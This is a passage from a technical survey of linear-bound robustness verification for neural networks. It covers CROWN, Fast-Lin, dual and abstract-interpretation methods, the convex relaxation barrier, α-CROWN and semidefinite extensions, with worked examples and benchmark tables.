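| ¾ (Fast-Lin) | 1.5 | −1.75 | −3.25 |
| 1 (CROWN) | 0.5 | −2 | −3 |

The best slope for f leaves five times the smallest possible area. The reason is visible in the linear bounds as functions of α:

f ≥ (α − ½)x₁ + (α + ½)x₂ + α − 1

g ≥ (α − 1)x₁ + (α + 1)x₂ + α − 2

In both outputs, the first neuron contributes αx₁ and the second a negative multiple of x₁. The best slope makes the two cancel, so an attacker gains nothing by changing x₁. In f the second neuron contributes −½x₁, so the best slope is ½. In g the second neuron's weight is twice as large, so the best slope is 1. The area rule uses only the first neuron's ℓ and u, which are the same for both outputs, so it must pick the same slope for both.

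Upper bounds have the same problem. Fast-Lin's upper bound on f is 3, which is exact, while CROWN's is 3.5. The tie-break at the second neuron causes the difference. Choosing α = 0 there would have left the same area and given the exact bound of 3.

Tighter lines can still help. In *Fastened CROWN*, Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) call one lower line tighter than another if it is higher everywhere inside the interval. They proved that switching to lines that are tighter in this sense never loosens CROWN's final bound, as long as CROWN uses the same lines for a neuron throughout the computation. But two ReLU lower lines with different slopes cross at the origin, so neither is higher everywhere and the theorem does not rank them. They can be ranked by area, but that ranking is a poor guide to which line gives the tighter final bound.

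Lyu and colleagues also proved that CROWN's substitution gives the same bound as solving a linear program with the same lower and upper line for each neuron. So once ℓ and u are given, a method that uses one line on each side can improve the bound only by choosing different lines.

Later work has kept the area rule mainly as a starting point. In *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) note that minimum-area lines are optimal only for the single neuron and may not give the tightest bound on the output. Luna still uses the adaptive slopes by default, and starts an optimisation from them when the user requests a tighter bound.

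### Tangents and chords for smooth functions

The recursion never uses the fact that the activation is a ReLU. For tanh, sigmoid and arctan, Zhang and colleagues only had to supply the lines. All three functions are S-shaped, curving upwards (convex) for negative inputs and downwards (concave) for positive ones. On a concave stretch, the chord between two points on the curve lies below it, and any tangent lies above it. On a convex stretch, it is the other way round. This gives three cases:

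| Range of ẑ | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ ≥ 0 | chord between the endpoints | tangent at any point d in the range |
| u ≤ 0 | tangent at any point d in the range | chord between the endpoints |
| ℓ < 0 < u | line through the right endpoint that touches the curve at some d ≤ 0 | line through the left endpoint that touches the curve at some d ≥ 0 |

In the first two cases, d can be chosen freely. Choosing the midpoint of the interval leaves the least area between the tangent and the curve, because the area under a line over an interval is the interval's width times the line's height at the midpoint, and no valid line can be closer to the curve there than the tangent that touches it.

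When the range includes zero, the chord usually crosses the curve and bounds it on neither side. The upper line must instead pass through the left endpoint with the slope of the curve at the point of contact:

(h(d) − h(ℓ))/(d − ℓ) = h′(d)

No formula solves this equation for d, so CROWN uses a binary search. Luna searches a table of values computed in advance. If the solution lies beyond u, the chord is a valid upper line, and CROWN uses it. An approximate d is safe only if it is closer to zero than the exact solution, which makes the line through the endpoint slightly too steep. If d is too far from zero, part of the curve lies above the line, and the certificate is no longer a proof.

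For a sigmoid on [−2, 2], the search gives d ≈ 0.92 and the upper line 0.204ẑ + 0.527. By symmetry, the lower line is 0.204ẑ + 0.473. The lines are about 0.055 apart, so they fit the curve closely.

Even so, looser lines can give tighter output bounds. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two sigmoid neurons, both with the input range [−2, 2]. The property holds if the output is always positive. With the close-fitting lines above, the computed output range is [−0.079, 6.073], which includes negative values, so the property isn't proved. Replacing these lines with the tangents at the two endpoints, which are about six times as far apart, shrinks the range to [0.177, 5.817] and proves the property. The endpoint tangents are flatter and exact at the ends of the range. At ẑ =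 2, the close-fitting upper line has the value 0.935, while the sigmoid and its tangent are both at 0.881. An average over the whole range doesn't show this difference, but it matters when the worst input pushes a neuron to the end of its range.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues also compared three verifiers with different rules for S-shaped functions on 20 trained networks. One tool certified the largest radius on 13 networks and another on the remaining seven, often by only about 1%. Each rule had been described as tight by its own measure. The researchers conclude that tightness has to be defined for the whole network, which makes choosing the lines a non-convex optimisation problem. Lyu and colleagues had already tried optimising the lines. On eight-layer CIFAR-10 networks, this raised CROWN's certified radius by 29% to 38% with sigmoid activations and by 9% to 17% with ReLUs, which suggests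 that the fixed rules lose more tightness on smooth functions.

GELU and Swish, which are common in language models, dip below zero before they rise, so the three cases do not cover them. Kern and colleagues build lines for such functions by fixing a slope m and shifting the line up until no part of the curve is above it. The required intercept is the largest value of h(ẑ) − mẑ on the interval, which occurs either at an endpoint or where h′(ẑ) = m. This is the same one-neuron problem as in Dvijotham and colleagues' dual, with the sign reversed, so the sigmoid calculation there gives the upper line 0.16ẑ + 0.58. When h′(ẑ) = m has no closed-form solution, Kern and colleagues first enclose the function between two piecewise linear ones, which are easy to maximise over.

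Their approach also takes less code. For the activation functions that both tools support, it needs 154 lines, while the hand-written rules in α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN with adjustable slopes, take 1,340. The recursion can also handle operations with more than one input, if someone finds linear bounds for them. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applies linear bounds to the multiplications inside vision transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network.

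### Quadratic bounds

Zhang and colleagues also allowed parabolas in place of lines. After one substitution, the bound is a quadratic function of the previous layer's activations. This function is generally not convex, so minimising it would be another hard problem. To compute a lower bound, they therefore bound the activation function from below with parabolas that curve upwards and from above with straight lines. This gives a convex quadratic program, which they solve by projected gradient descent.

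At the first neuron of the example, the parabola ¼ẑ(ẑ + 1) meets the ReLU at −1, 0 and 3 and stays below it between those points. It gives f ≥ −1.5625, which is better than Fast-Lin or CROWN with lines, but g ≥ −3.5, which is worse than both. So quadratic bounds still depend on choosing the right curve for each output. They also weaken the guarantee slightly, because gradient descent returns too high a value if it stops before reaching the minimum, whereas linear bounds are valid as computed. In networks with more than two layers, the quadratic program covers only the last part of the network and uses interval bounds for the activations below it. Zhang and colleagues' published code supports quadratic bounds only for two-layer ReLU networks.

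### Measurements

The experiments used the same ReLU networks, test images and rival classes as the Fast-Lin paper, so the two methods' results are directly comparable. The figures below are again for a randomly chosen rival class.

| Network | Norm | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 4×[1024] | ℓ₁ | 1.576 (1.80 s) | 1.882 (3.54 s) | 19% |
| | ℓ₂ | 0.189 (1.78 s) | 0.228 (3.79 s) | 21% |
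| | ℓ∞ | 0.0082 (1.53 s) | 0.0100 (3.57 s) | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 7×[1024] | ℓ₁ | 0.865 (13.2 s) | 1.091 (22.4 s) | 26% |
| | ℓ₂ | 0.059 (12.6 s) | 0.075 (21.8 s) | 26% |
| | ℓ∞ | 0.0013 (9.0 s) | 0.0017 (16.7 s) | 26% |

CROWN took between 1.7 and 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin in these runs. The paper's text puts the increase at less than a factor of two, but its table contradicts this for the MNIST network. Using separate matrices for the upper and lower bounds should roughly double the time.

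The area rule increased the average certified radius by 8% to 28% across all the large networks, norms and rival classes tested, although CROWN can do worse than Fast-Lin on a single query, as it does for f. Deeper networks gained more. On MNIST in the ℓ∞ norm, the gain was 9% with two layers, 16% with three and 21% with four. The improvement probably accumulates because tighter bounds in one layer give smaller ranges in the next. On the three-layer network, CROWN's radius of 0.0258 even exceeds the 0.0243 that Weng and colleagues obtained by solving a linear program at the output, because their program used Fast-Lin's bounds for the hidden layers.

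CROWN's certified radii are still small. On both the four-layer MNIST network and the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the attack distance is 13 times CROWN's radius, compared with 16 times Fast-Lin's. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.0017 is less than half of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so the certified region contains no other 8-bit image. The networks were trained in the ordinary way, and better lines alone were not enough to give them useful certificates.

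For smooth activations, Zhang and colleagues trained separate networks to roughly the same accuracy as the ReLU ones. The ℓ∞ radii were:

| Network | ReLU | tanh | Sigmoid | arctan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 3×[1024] | 0.0258 (1.4 s) | 0.0118 (1.8 s) | 0.0212 (1.8 s) | 0.0136 (1.8 s) |
| CIFAR-10 6×[2048] | 0.0011 (49 s) | 0.0006 (60 s) | – | 0.0006 (58 s) |

The experiments left out sigmoid networks on CIFAR-10 because their accuracy was much worse. Once the upper and lower lines were available, handling smooth functions added only about 20% to the running time on CIFAR-10 and 30% on MNIST.

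It is harder to judge how good these radii are. On MNIST, the tanh network's radius is less than half the ReLU network's, which could mean that the bounds are looser or that the network is easier to fool. Attack distances for the smooth networks would separate the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues give none. They also did not run Dvijotham and colleagues' dual, the other method available at the time for deep networks with these activations.

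Zhang and colleagues measured all of these times on a single processor thread to keep the comparison with other methods fair, although matrix products parallelise well. Even so, the six-layer CIFAR-10 networks, with more than 10,000 neurons, took only about a minute per image. The code in their repository, *RecurJac and CROWN*, runs without a GPU. A later GPU version, in a separate repository, also covers convolutional layers.

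## Whether CROWN descends from the dual methods

Fast-Lin gave the same numbers as Wong and Kolter's backward pass on the small example, and on ReLU networks CROWN differs from Fast-Lin only in its choice of lower line. CROWN therefore looks like a dual method in different notation. Showing that it descends from the dual methods requires separate historical evidence, because two methods can compute the same bound without either having influenced the other.

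### One calculation in two notations

For ReLU networks, the dual already covered CROWN's slopes. Wong and Kolter's Theorem 1 allows every α between 0 and 1, and they fixed α = u/(u − ℓ) only afterwards.

Salman and colleagues made the connection general in 2019. They start from a relaxation with one lower line, αẑ + β, and one upper line, γẑ + δ, around each activation function, and they form its dual. The part of the dual objective that depends on a single neuron's ẑ is

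(ν − γ[ν̂]₊ + α[−ν̂]₊)·ẑ − δ[ν̂]₊ + β[−ν̂]₊,

and the bound has to allow for the worst ẑ between ℓ and u. At an unstable neuron ẑ can have either sign, so any non-zero coefficient in front of it makes the worst case worse. The best ν for this neuron makes the coefficient zero:

ν = γν̂ if ν̂ ≥ 0,  ν = αν̂ if ν̂ < 0

Salman and colleagues call this solution greedy because it takes the best value for each neuron, working backwards from the output, regardless of the effect on earlier layers. If the upper line is the edge of the triangle, this is exactly Wong and Kolter's rule. Setting α = u/(u − ℓ) then gives Fast-Lin, and setting α to 1 or 0 by the area rule gives CROWN. Since the formula works for any valid pair of lines, it also gives a dual derivation of CROWN for tanh and sigmoid networks, which Wong and Kolter's theorem does not cover.

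The vectors in the two derivations differ only in sign. CROWN starts from c and the dual from −c, so CROWN's "positive weight" is the dual's "negative ν̂". For a ReLU network the full correspondence is:

| Role | Wong and Kolter | Fast-Lin | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights reaching layer i | −ν̂ᵢ | Aᵢ₊₁Wᵢ | a, before the lines |
| Weights after the relaxation | −νᵢ | Aᵢ | a, after the lines |
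| Slope for a positive weight | α, fixed at u/(u − ℓ) | u/(u − ℓ) | α, either 1 or 0 |
| Slope for a negative weight | u/(u − ℓ) | u/(u − ℓ) | γ = u/(u − ℓ) |
| Cost of the upper line | ℓ[ν]₊ | −AᵢHᵢ | a·δ, with a before the lines |
| Bias term | −νᵢᵀbᵢ₋₁ | Aᵢbᵢ₋₁ | a·bᵢ₋₁, with a after the lines |
| Input term | −x₀ᵀν̂₁ − ε‖ν̂₁‖q | A₁x₀ − ε‖A₁‖q | a·x₀ − ε‖a‖q |
| Result | J | closed-form lower bound | returned value |

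The output g = z₁ − 2z₂ provides a check. CROWN's slope at the first neuron is 1, and its weights go from (1, −2) to (1, −1) to (0, 2) at the input. With the same slope, the dual pass starts from ν̂ = (−1, 2), and the rule gives ν = (−1, 1). Multiplying by the transposed weights gives ν̂₁ = (0, −2). These are CROWN's vectors with the signs reversed. The terms of J are +1 for the bias, −2 for the perturbation and −2·1 for the relaxation, so J = −3, the same bound as CROWN's.

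This check also shows a sign error in Salman and colleagues' paper, where the printed formula adds the upper line's intercept term, δ[ν̂]₊, instead of subtracting it. As printed, the formula would give g ≥ 1, although the true minimum is −3. The error is only in the written formula and does not affect the equivalence, since with the correct sign the term equals Wong and Kolter's ℓ[ν]₊.

The equivalence assumes that both methods use the same ℓ and u. It doesn't cover CROWN's quadratic bounds, which need more than the greedy formula, or Fast-Lip, which bounds the gradient and is entirely outside Salman and colleagues' framework. Interval arithmetic is closely related. Backward substitution can stop after k layers and use the numerical bounds it finds there, and with k = 1 this becomes interval bound propagation.

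The two views also agree when one solves the relaxation exactly instead of greedily. For ReLU networks this follows from linear programming duality, since the best dual bound equals the LP minimum. Salman and colleagues proved the same for relaxations with curved bounding functions, as long as the slopes of those functions stay finite. A user can therefore solve whichever problem is more convenient. For smooth activation functions, Salman and colleagues recommend the Lagrangian dual of the original problem, partly because the tightest relaxation of such a function may have no simple formula.

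### The same bounds from program analysis

A third group of researchers arrived at these bounds from the analysis of computer programs. Abstract interpretation proves facts about a program without running it on every input. At each step it keeps a simple set guaranteed to contain all the values the variables could have, and every instruction needs a rule, called a transformer, for updating the set. A neural network is a program with only a few kinds of instruction, so it needs only a few transformers. In 2018, Gehr and colleagues presented AI², a tool that applied the idea to networks, but its ReLU transformer was looser than necessary.

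Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, improved the transformers in a system called DeepZ. Its sets are zonotopes, which consist of all the values that linear expressions take when their variables range independently over [−1, 1]. At an unstable ReLU, DeepZ uses the same parallelogram as Fast-Lin and introduces a new variable η for the position between the two parallel lines. In the small example this gives

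z₁ = ¾ẑ₁ + ⅜ + ⅜η₁,  z₂ = ½ẑ₂ + ½ + ½η₂,

and therefore

f = ¼x₁ + (5/4)x₂ + ⅝ + ⅜η₁ − ½η₂.

The smallest value of this expression is −1.75, the same as Fast-Lin's bound. DeepZ works forwards from the input, while Fast-Lin substitutes backwards from the output. The direction doesn't change the result, because each neuron has a single slope and the two methods multiply the same matrices in a different order.

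Neurify, a ReLU verifier that Shiqi Wang and colleagues published in 2018, uses the same pair of parallel lines. It adds branch and bound and can return a concrete adversarial example if one exists. Salman and colleagues list Neurify with the dual methods in their introduction but with the primal ones in their review of earlier work. When methods give the same bounds, whether they are called primal or dual depends mostly on how their inventors explained them.

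DeepPoly, the counterpart of CROWN, gives each neuron two numerical bounds and two linear ones (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*). It bounds a neuron by backsubstitution, the same procedure as CROWN's backward recursion. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025), which uses DeepPoly as its running example, describes it as one of the most widely used certifiers based on abstract interpretation.

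The ReLU rules also agree, although they compare different areas. DeepPoly chooses the smaller of two triangles, one with the lower line z ≥ 0 and one with z ≥ ẑ. Their areas are ½u(u − ℓ) and ½|ℓ|(u − ℓ), so it chooses slope 1 when u is larger than |ℓ| and slope 0 when it is smaller. CROWN measures only the area between the lower line and the ReLU. Since both triangles have the same upper line, the two measures differ by a constant, and minimizing either gives the same slope. For the first neuron of the example, the areas for slopes 0 and 1 are 6 and 2 by DeepPoly's measure and 4.5 and 0.5 by CROWN's. The rules can differ only when u = |ℓ|, where the areas tie, but the choice of slope there can still change the final bound, as it did for f.

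According to Salman and colleagues, translating the notation shows that DeepZ matches Fast-Lin and DeepPoly matches CROWN. They quote Singh, Gehr and colleagues, who invented DeepZ and DeepPoly, as agreeing in *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019) that each pair has "the same precision".

The equality holds in exact arithmetic. A computer rounds every operation, and a barely positive bound could be positive only because of rounding. DeepZ and DeepPoly account for rounding, so their certificates are sound for the arithmetic the computer performs. Singh and colleagues also combined DeepPoly with a method that splits the input region into parts, and used the combination to prove robustness to image rotations, which a per-pixel limit describes poorly.

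### What the publication record supports

The order of publication was:

| Date | Method | Route to the bound | Lower slope at an unstable ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Wong and Kolter | dual of the LP | u/(u − ℓ) |
| March 2018 | Dvijotham and colleagues | Lagrangian dual, by search | none fixed |
| April 2018 | Fast-Lin | substitution of lines | u/(u − ℓ) |
| December 2018 | DeepZ | program analysis | u/(u − ℓ) |
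| December 2018 | Neurify | linear bounds with branch and bound | u/(u − ℓ) |
| December 2018 | CROWN | substitution of lines | 1 or 0 |
| January 2019 | DeepPoly | program analysis | 1 or 0 |

The dates up to April 2018 are preprint dates and the later ones are conference dates, so the gap between the two groups is smaller than it looks.

The link from Fast-Lin to CROWN is the clearest. The two papers share four authors and a set of test networks. Zhang and colleagues present Fast-Lin as a special case of their framework and CROWN's flexible slopes as an advance on Fast-Lin.

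It is harder to decide whether Fast-Lin in turn came from Wong and Kolter. Wong and Kolter's preprint was five months older, and Weng and colleagues discuss it at some length. They acknowledge that the two algorithms for layer-wise bounds are the same, but they call the frameworks "entirely different" and say that these "coincidentally produce the same procedure". They say they chose parallel lines to save computation, whereas Wong and Kolter gave "a quite different justification".

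"Entirely different" is too strong as a description of the mathematics, given the correspondence above. Weng and colleagues list as one difference that they use binary search and Wong and Kolter use Newton's method, but this concerns only the search for the largest certifiable ε. The bound inside the search is the same, and Wong and Kolter also ran the search on finished networks, in five or six steps per image.

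The statement is credible as an account of how Weng and colleagues found the method. They never mention a dual variable in their derivation, and saving computation is reason enough to choose parallel lines. DeepZ provides some further support, since researchers in another field arrived at the same parallelogram. Still, the only direct evidence for independence is Weng and colleagues' own word. Their originality was at stake, and they knew of the earlier paper by the time they published. Wong and Kolter were first, but the record doesn't establish that Weng and colleagues borrowed from them.

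The main evidence for a direct link from Wong and Kolter to CROWN is a citation and a baseline. Zhang and colleagues credit Wong and Kolter with relaxing the mixed-integer problem to a linear program. In their experiments on small networks, they solve that program exactly for every neuron and compare the result with CROWN's. So they knew the work well and regarded the LP as a standard to measure against, but CROWN's algorithm takes nothing from it. They contrast their adjustable slope only with Fast-Lin's fixed one, even though Wong and Kolter's theorem had left the slope, α, free a year earlier. If they had developed CROWN from the dual, they would probably have started from the free α and mentioned it.

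Salman and colleagues' paper is also the closest thing to a later account by CROWN's inventors, because its authors include Huan Zhang, CROWN's first author, and Cho-Jui Hsieh, who worked on both CROWN and Fast-Lin. Its overview diagram has arrows from the LP dual to Fast-Lin and to CROWN. According to the appendix, these arrows mark special cases, though they could be mistaken for lines of descent. Restricting the relaxation to one line on each side turns the general method into the particular one. In the same appendix, Salman and colleagues describe DeepZ and Fast-Lin as "originating from different perspectives".

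DeepPoly and CROWN seem to have been developed independently. They appeared about a month apart, too close together for either to have built on the other's conference paper. The CROWN paper cites AI² but not DeepZ, Neurify or DeepPoly. DeepZ and Neurify appeared at the same conference as CROWN, and DeepZ also extended linear bounds beyond the ReLU, to tanh and sigmoid.

Dvijotham and colleagues' dual is mathematically related to CROWN but played no visible part in its development. De Palma and colleagues reproduced CROWN's bound on ReLU networks by taking the multipliers μ = ν and λ = ν̂ from CROWN's backward pass. For g these are μ = (−1, 1) and λ = (−1, 2), and the dual function again gives −3. The bounds agree for a reason that also applies to other activation functions. The Lagrangian dual uses the activation function itself where CROWN uses a line. The function never crosses the line,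 so the dual's value cannot be lower than CROWN's. It cannot be higher either, because each of CROWN's lines touches the function somewhere in the range.

CROWN's bound is thus one point in the space that Dvijotham and colleagues search, but Zhang and colleagues did not find it by searching there. They mention the Lagrangian dual only in passing, and their algorithm has no multipliers to update. The documented predecessor of CROWN is Fast-Lin, and CROWN's connection to both duals is an equivalence that Zhang and colleagues helped work out a year later.

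## How much is lost by not solving the linear program

Wong and Kolter's bound, Fast-Lin and CROWN each evaluate a dual problem at one point without optimizing it. Their lower bounds therefore fall below the LP minimum, which is itself below the true minimum. For f in the small example, Fast-Lin gives −1.75, the LP gives −1.5 and the true minimum is −1. Skipping the LP therefore loosens the bound by 0.25, and the triangle relaxation loosens it by another 0.5. If trained networks behave the same way, a tighter relaxation would improve the bounds more than solving the LP would.

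### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues worked out the best bound available to a method that relaxes each neuron separately. The tightest convex relaxation of one neuron is the convex hull of its activation function's graph between ℓ and u. For a ReLU, this is the triangle. For tanh, the edge of the hull consists of straight segments and pieces of the curve. Once ℓ and u are fixed, the best bound is the minimum of the output over these hulls.

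They proved that this minimisation has the same optimum as both the dual of the relaxed problem, which is the kind Wong and Kolter used, and the Lagrangian dual of the original problem. Dvijotham and colleagues had already shown this for ReLU networks. The new result also covers sigmoid, tanh, step functions, polynomials, and max-pooling with non-overlapping windows.

Salman and colleagues call this shared optimum a convex relaxation barrier. No choice of lines, slopes or multipliers can give a tighter bound while the method treats neurons one at a time. The convex hull of all the values that the whole network can take is a tighter set, but finding it is no easier than exact verification.

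### Measuring the two losses

Salman and colleagues computed the barrier for trained ReLU networks to see how far it is from the exact answer. They first solved LPs for the hidden neurons to get the tightest ℓ and u, then solved the LPs for the rival classes. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 years of processor time in total. For comparison, they also ran Wong and Kolter's one-pass bound, the PGD attack, and Tjeng and colleagues' exact mixed-integer verifier with a one-hour time limit.

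These are the error rates for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each:

| Training and ε | Errors found by PGD | Errors confirmed by exact solver | Errors not ruled out by exact solver | Bound with all LPs solved | One-pass bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial, 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| standard, 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
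| dual bound, 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| dual bound, 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

On the adversarially trained network, solving every LP lowers the bound by just under 10 points. The exact solver ran out of time on many images, so its results only place the true error between 16.25% and 34.37%. The relaxation therefore adds at least 27 points to the error bound, and perhaps as many as 45. PGD found nearly all the errors that the exact solver confirmed, but this is weak evidence about the images the solver left undecided.

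The figures for the network trained on the dual bound at ε = 0.1 are all close together. The LPs lower the one-pass bound by 1.1 points, the exact solver lowers it by another 2.8, and the attack misses only about one image in a hundred that an attacker could change. Training had already shaped this network to suit the one-pass bound.

At ε = 0.3, by contrast, nearly all the looseness comes from the fixed slopes and very little from the triangles. The one-pass bound is 7 points too high, and solving the LPs removes 6.7 of those points. Salman and colleagues give this case little weight because the network also misclassifies 39% of unaltered digits.

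They also compared certified radii, though on only ten images per data set. For MNIST networks with standard or adversarial training, the distance PGD needed to find an adversarial example was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. For those trained on the dual bound, the ratio was below 1.5. On CIFAR-10, it was between 1.5 and 2 for every network. Solving all the LPs only narrowed these gaps.

### α-CROWN: gradient ascent on the slopes

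The loss from fixed slopes turned out to take little computation to recover. Zhang and colleagues had set each lower slope in CROWN to 0 or 1 by comparing areas. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead optimised the slopes, written α, in a method now known as α-CROWN. It starts from slopes chosen by a quick rule, computes the bound, and differentiates it with respect to every α. It then moves each α a small step in the direction that raises the bound and clips it to the interval from 0 to 1. The method runs on a GPU with ordinary training software.

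In the small example, the bound on f depends on the first neuron's slope as follows:

f ≥ −1.5 − |α − ½|

CROWN's choice of α = 1 gives a bound of −2. Lowering α by ¼ twice raises the bound to −1.75 and then to −1.5, which is the LP minimum. For g the bound is α − 4, so the search leaves α at 1 and returns −3. Each output can have its own slope, which the area rule did not allow.

With ℓ and u fixed, the best slopes reproduce the LP minimum, as in Wong and Kolter's dual. (The paper's formula for the lower bound has a minimum over α where it should have a maximum.) But α-CROWN need not keep ℓ and u fixed. It computes them by backward passes too, so they depend on the slopes in earlier layers, and the gradient includes this dependence. A better slope in one layer can narrow a neuron's range in the next and so shrink its triangle. An LP solver cannot do this, because the problem is no longer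 linear once ℓ and u are variables.

We can see the effect by adding a third neuron to the example, with pre-activation ẑ₃ = z₂ − z₁ − 1.5 = −f − 1.5, and making the network's output ¼ − z₃. Since f is never below −1, the new neuron is always off and the output is always ¼. But CROWN's slopes only give the bounds −2 ≤ f ≤ 3.5, so ẑ₃ gets the range [−5, 0.5] and CROWN treats the neuron as unstable.

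| Method | Upper bound on ẑ₃ | Lower bound on the output |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| LP using CROWN's range for ẑ₃ | 0.5 | −0.20 |
| α-CROWN | 0 | +0.25 |

The upper bound on ẑ₃ is |α − ½|, where α is again the slope at the first neuron. When the search reaches α = ½, this bound is zero, which proves that the third neuron is off and makes the output bound exact. The LP, by contrast, finds the best point inside a triangle that is larger than necessary.

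Solving an LP for the third neuron too, as Salman and colleagues did for every hidden neuron, would give the same upper bound of 0. So α-CROWN does not get past the barrier, but it can come close with much less computation. Xu and colleagues plotted the bound over one run of 200 gradient steps. It started well below the bound from an LP built on quickly computed ranges, but soon overtook it. A new LP built on the optimised ranges was only slightly tighter. They say the gradient method takes a tenth to a hundredth of the computation needed to solve an LP.

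These results answer most of the objection Dvijotham and colleagues raised in 2018, that a search over the slopes of Wong and Kolter's backward network is not convex and may stop at a poor value. Xu and colleagues concede that gradient ascent may miss the best slopes, but a poor stopping point still gives a valid bound. Letting ℓ and u vary with the slopes makes the problem harder to solve exactly, but it also lets the search find bounds that a convex problem with fixed ranges excludes.

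Xu and colleagues also compared their α-CROWN verifier with one based on Lagrangian decomposition, which solves a convex problem. Both used branch and bound on the same CIFAR-10 networks. On the deep network, α-CROWN averaged 82 seconds per property and decomposition 230. On the wide network, the averages were 375 and 511 seconds. On the hardest properties of the base network, they were about equal, at 634 and 628 seconds. The verifiers differ in other ways, but there is no sign here that non-convexity slows α-CROWN much.

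### Tighter inequalities for a single neuron

Getting past the barrier requires information that separate triangles leave out. The ranges ℓ and u bound each neuron on its own, so they don't show which combinations of values can occur together.

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, still relax one neuron at a time. The triangle relates a neuron's output z to its pre-activation ẑ. Their relaxation instead relates z directly to the separate inputs that add up to ẑ, and takes the convex hull in that larger space.

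In the example, the second neuron computes max(x₁ − x₂, 0). The upper edge of its triangle is z₂ ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂ + 2). The new relaxation replaces this with two inequalities:

z₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 and z₂ ≤ 1 − x₂

Both inequalities hold because each input lies in [−1, 1]. The triangle's edge is their average, so it is weaker than the two together. Subtracting the first from z₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂ + 1 gives f ≥ x₂ ≥ −1, which is the exact minimum. This establishes the property f > −1.25, which the original LP could not prove.

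The general rule works as follows. Let ẑ = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. Write Lᵢ for the end of xᵢ's range that makes ẑ smaller, and Uᵢ for the other end. For a set I of inputs, let s(I) be the value of ẑ when the inputs in I are at Lᵢ and all the others are at Uᵢ. If s(I) is at least 0, but moving one more input h to L_h would make it negative, then

z ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ) + s(I) · (x_h − L_h)/(U_h − L_h),

where the sum runs over the inputs in I. Together with z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and the limits on the inputs, these inequalities describe the hull exactly.

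A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many of these inequalities, but most of them are never needed. An algorithm can take a point that the current relaxation allows and find the inequality that the point violates most, in time proportional to the number of inputs, so a verifier can add inequalities as needed. The resulting bounds can be much tighter than the triangle's. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues construct cases where the triangle overestimates z by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

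They built two verifiers on this result. OptC2V solves an LP with the extra inequalities, and FastC2V swaps them into a backward pass like CROWN's. On a standard set of benchmark networks, FastC2V did better than the best verifier that uses only triangles, which solves the weaker LP exactly.

### Constraints that link neurons

A multi-neuron relaxation encloses several neurons of one layer in a single convex set. For the two hidden neurons of the example, the joint hull includes the constraint z₁ − z₂ ≥ −1, which gives the exact answer for f. Such hulls take a lot of computation, so practical tools, such as kPoly by Singh and colleagues, limit how many neurons they group. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues describe kPoly as needing more computation than their own methods, but their methods certified more images in several of their tests.

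Cutting planes are more general. A cutting plane is a linear inequality that holds for everything the network can compute but rules out some points the relaxation allows. The inequality z₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 is one example. By weak duality, a verifier can add any non-negative multiple of such an inequality to its bound. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS extend α-CROWN this way, using a mixed-integer solver to look for useful cuts. Both also split neurons into cases.

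*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two cutting-plane tools, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, against perturbations of limited Euclidean length. On a small fully connected MNIST network, α-CROWN verified 1.5% of the images, and splitting alone raised this to 36%. Adding cuts raised it to 38% with BICCOS and 41% with GCP-CROWN, at about three minutes per image. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, splitting alone verified 5% of the images and both cutting-plane tools verified 6%, although attacks failed on 72.5%. When a query has too many unstable neurons, the solver apparently cannot find enough useful cuts in the time available.

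### Semidefinite information

Bound propagation is especially loose for Euclidean perturbations. It uses lines that hold for every combination of values within the neurons' ranges, which together form a box. A Euclidean perturbation only reaches a ball inside that box, and in n dimensions the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

Semidefinite programs can use the shape of the ball because they also have unknowns for products of neurons' values, collected in a matrix. This takes about n² unknowns for a layer of n neurons, and the running time grows with the cube of the network's size. Salman and colleagues point out that the triangle can still be tighter than a semidefinite program when a layer has only one neuron.

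Chiu and colleagues use semidefinite programming only to derive a better formula for the constant term in a linear bound. Their method, SDP-CROWN, can keep the coefficients g that α-CROWN finds for a layer and recompute the constant so that the bound is valid on the ball. For a weighted sum cᵀmax(x, 0) on a ball of radius ρ around x̂, the new constant is

−½(λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ), with φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ, 0).

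The norms are Euclidean, and λ is a dual variable, the only new variable for the whole layer. Any positive λ gives a valid bound, so gradient ascent can adjust it together with the slopes.

For the function −max(x₁, 0) − max(x₂, 0) on the unit disc around zero, ordinary bound propagation gives the linear lower bound −½x₁ − ½x₂ − 1, whose minimum on the disc is about −1.71. With the same coefficients and the best λ, SDP-CROWN replaces the constant −1 with about −0.71. This raises the bound's minimum to about −1.41, which is the function's true minimum. When the ball is centred at zero, the new constant can be smaller in magnitude than the old one by a factor of up to √n. Chiu and colleagues proved this only for a single ReLU layer and relied on experiments for deeper networks.

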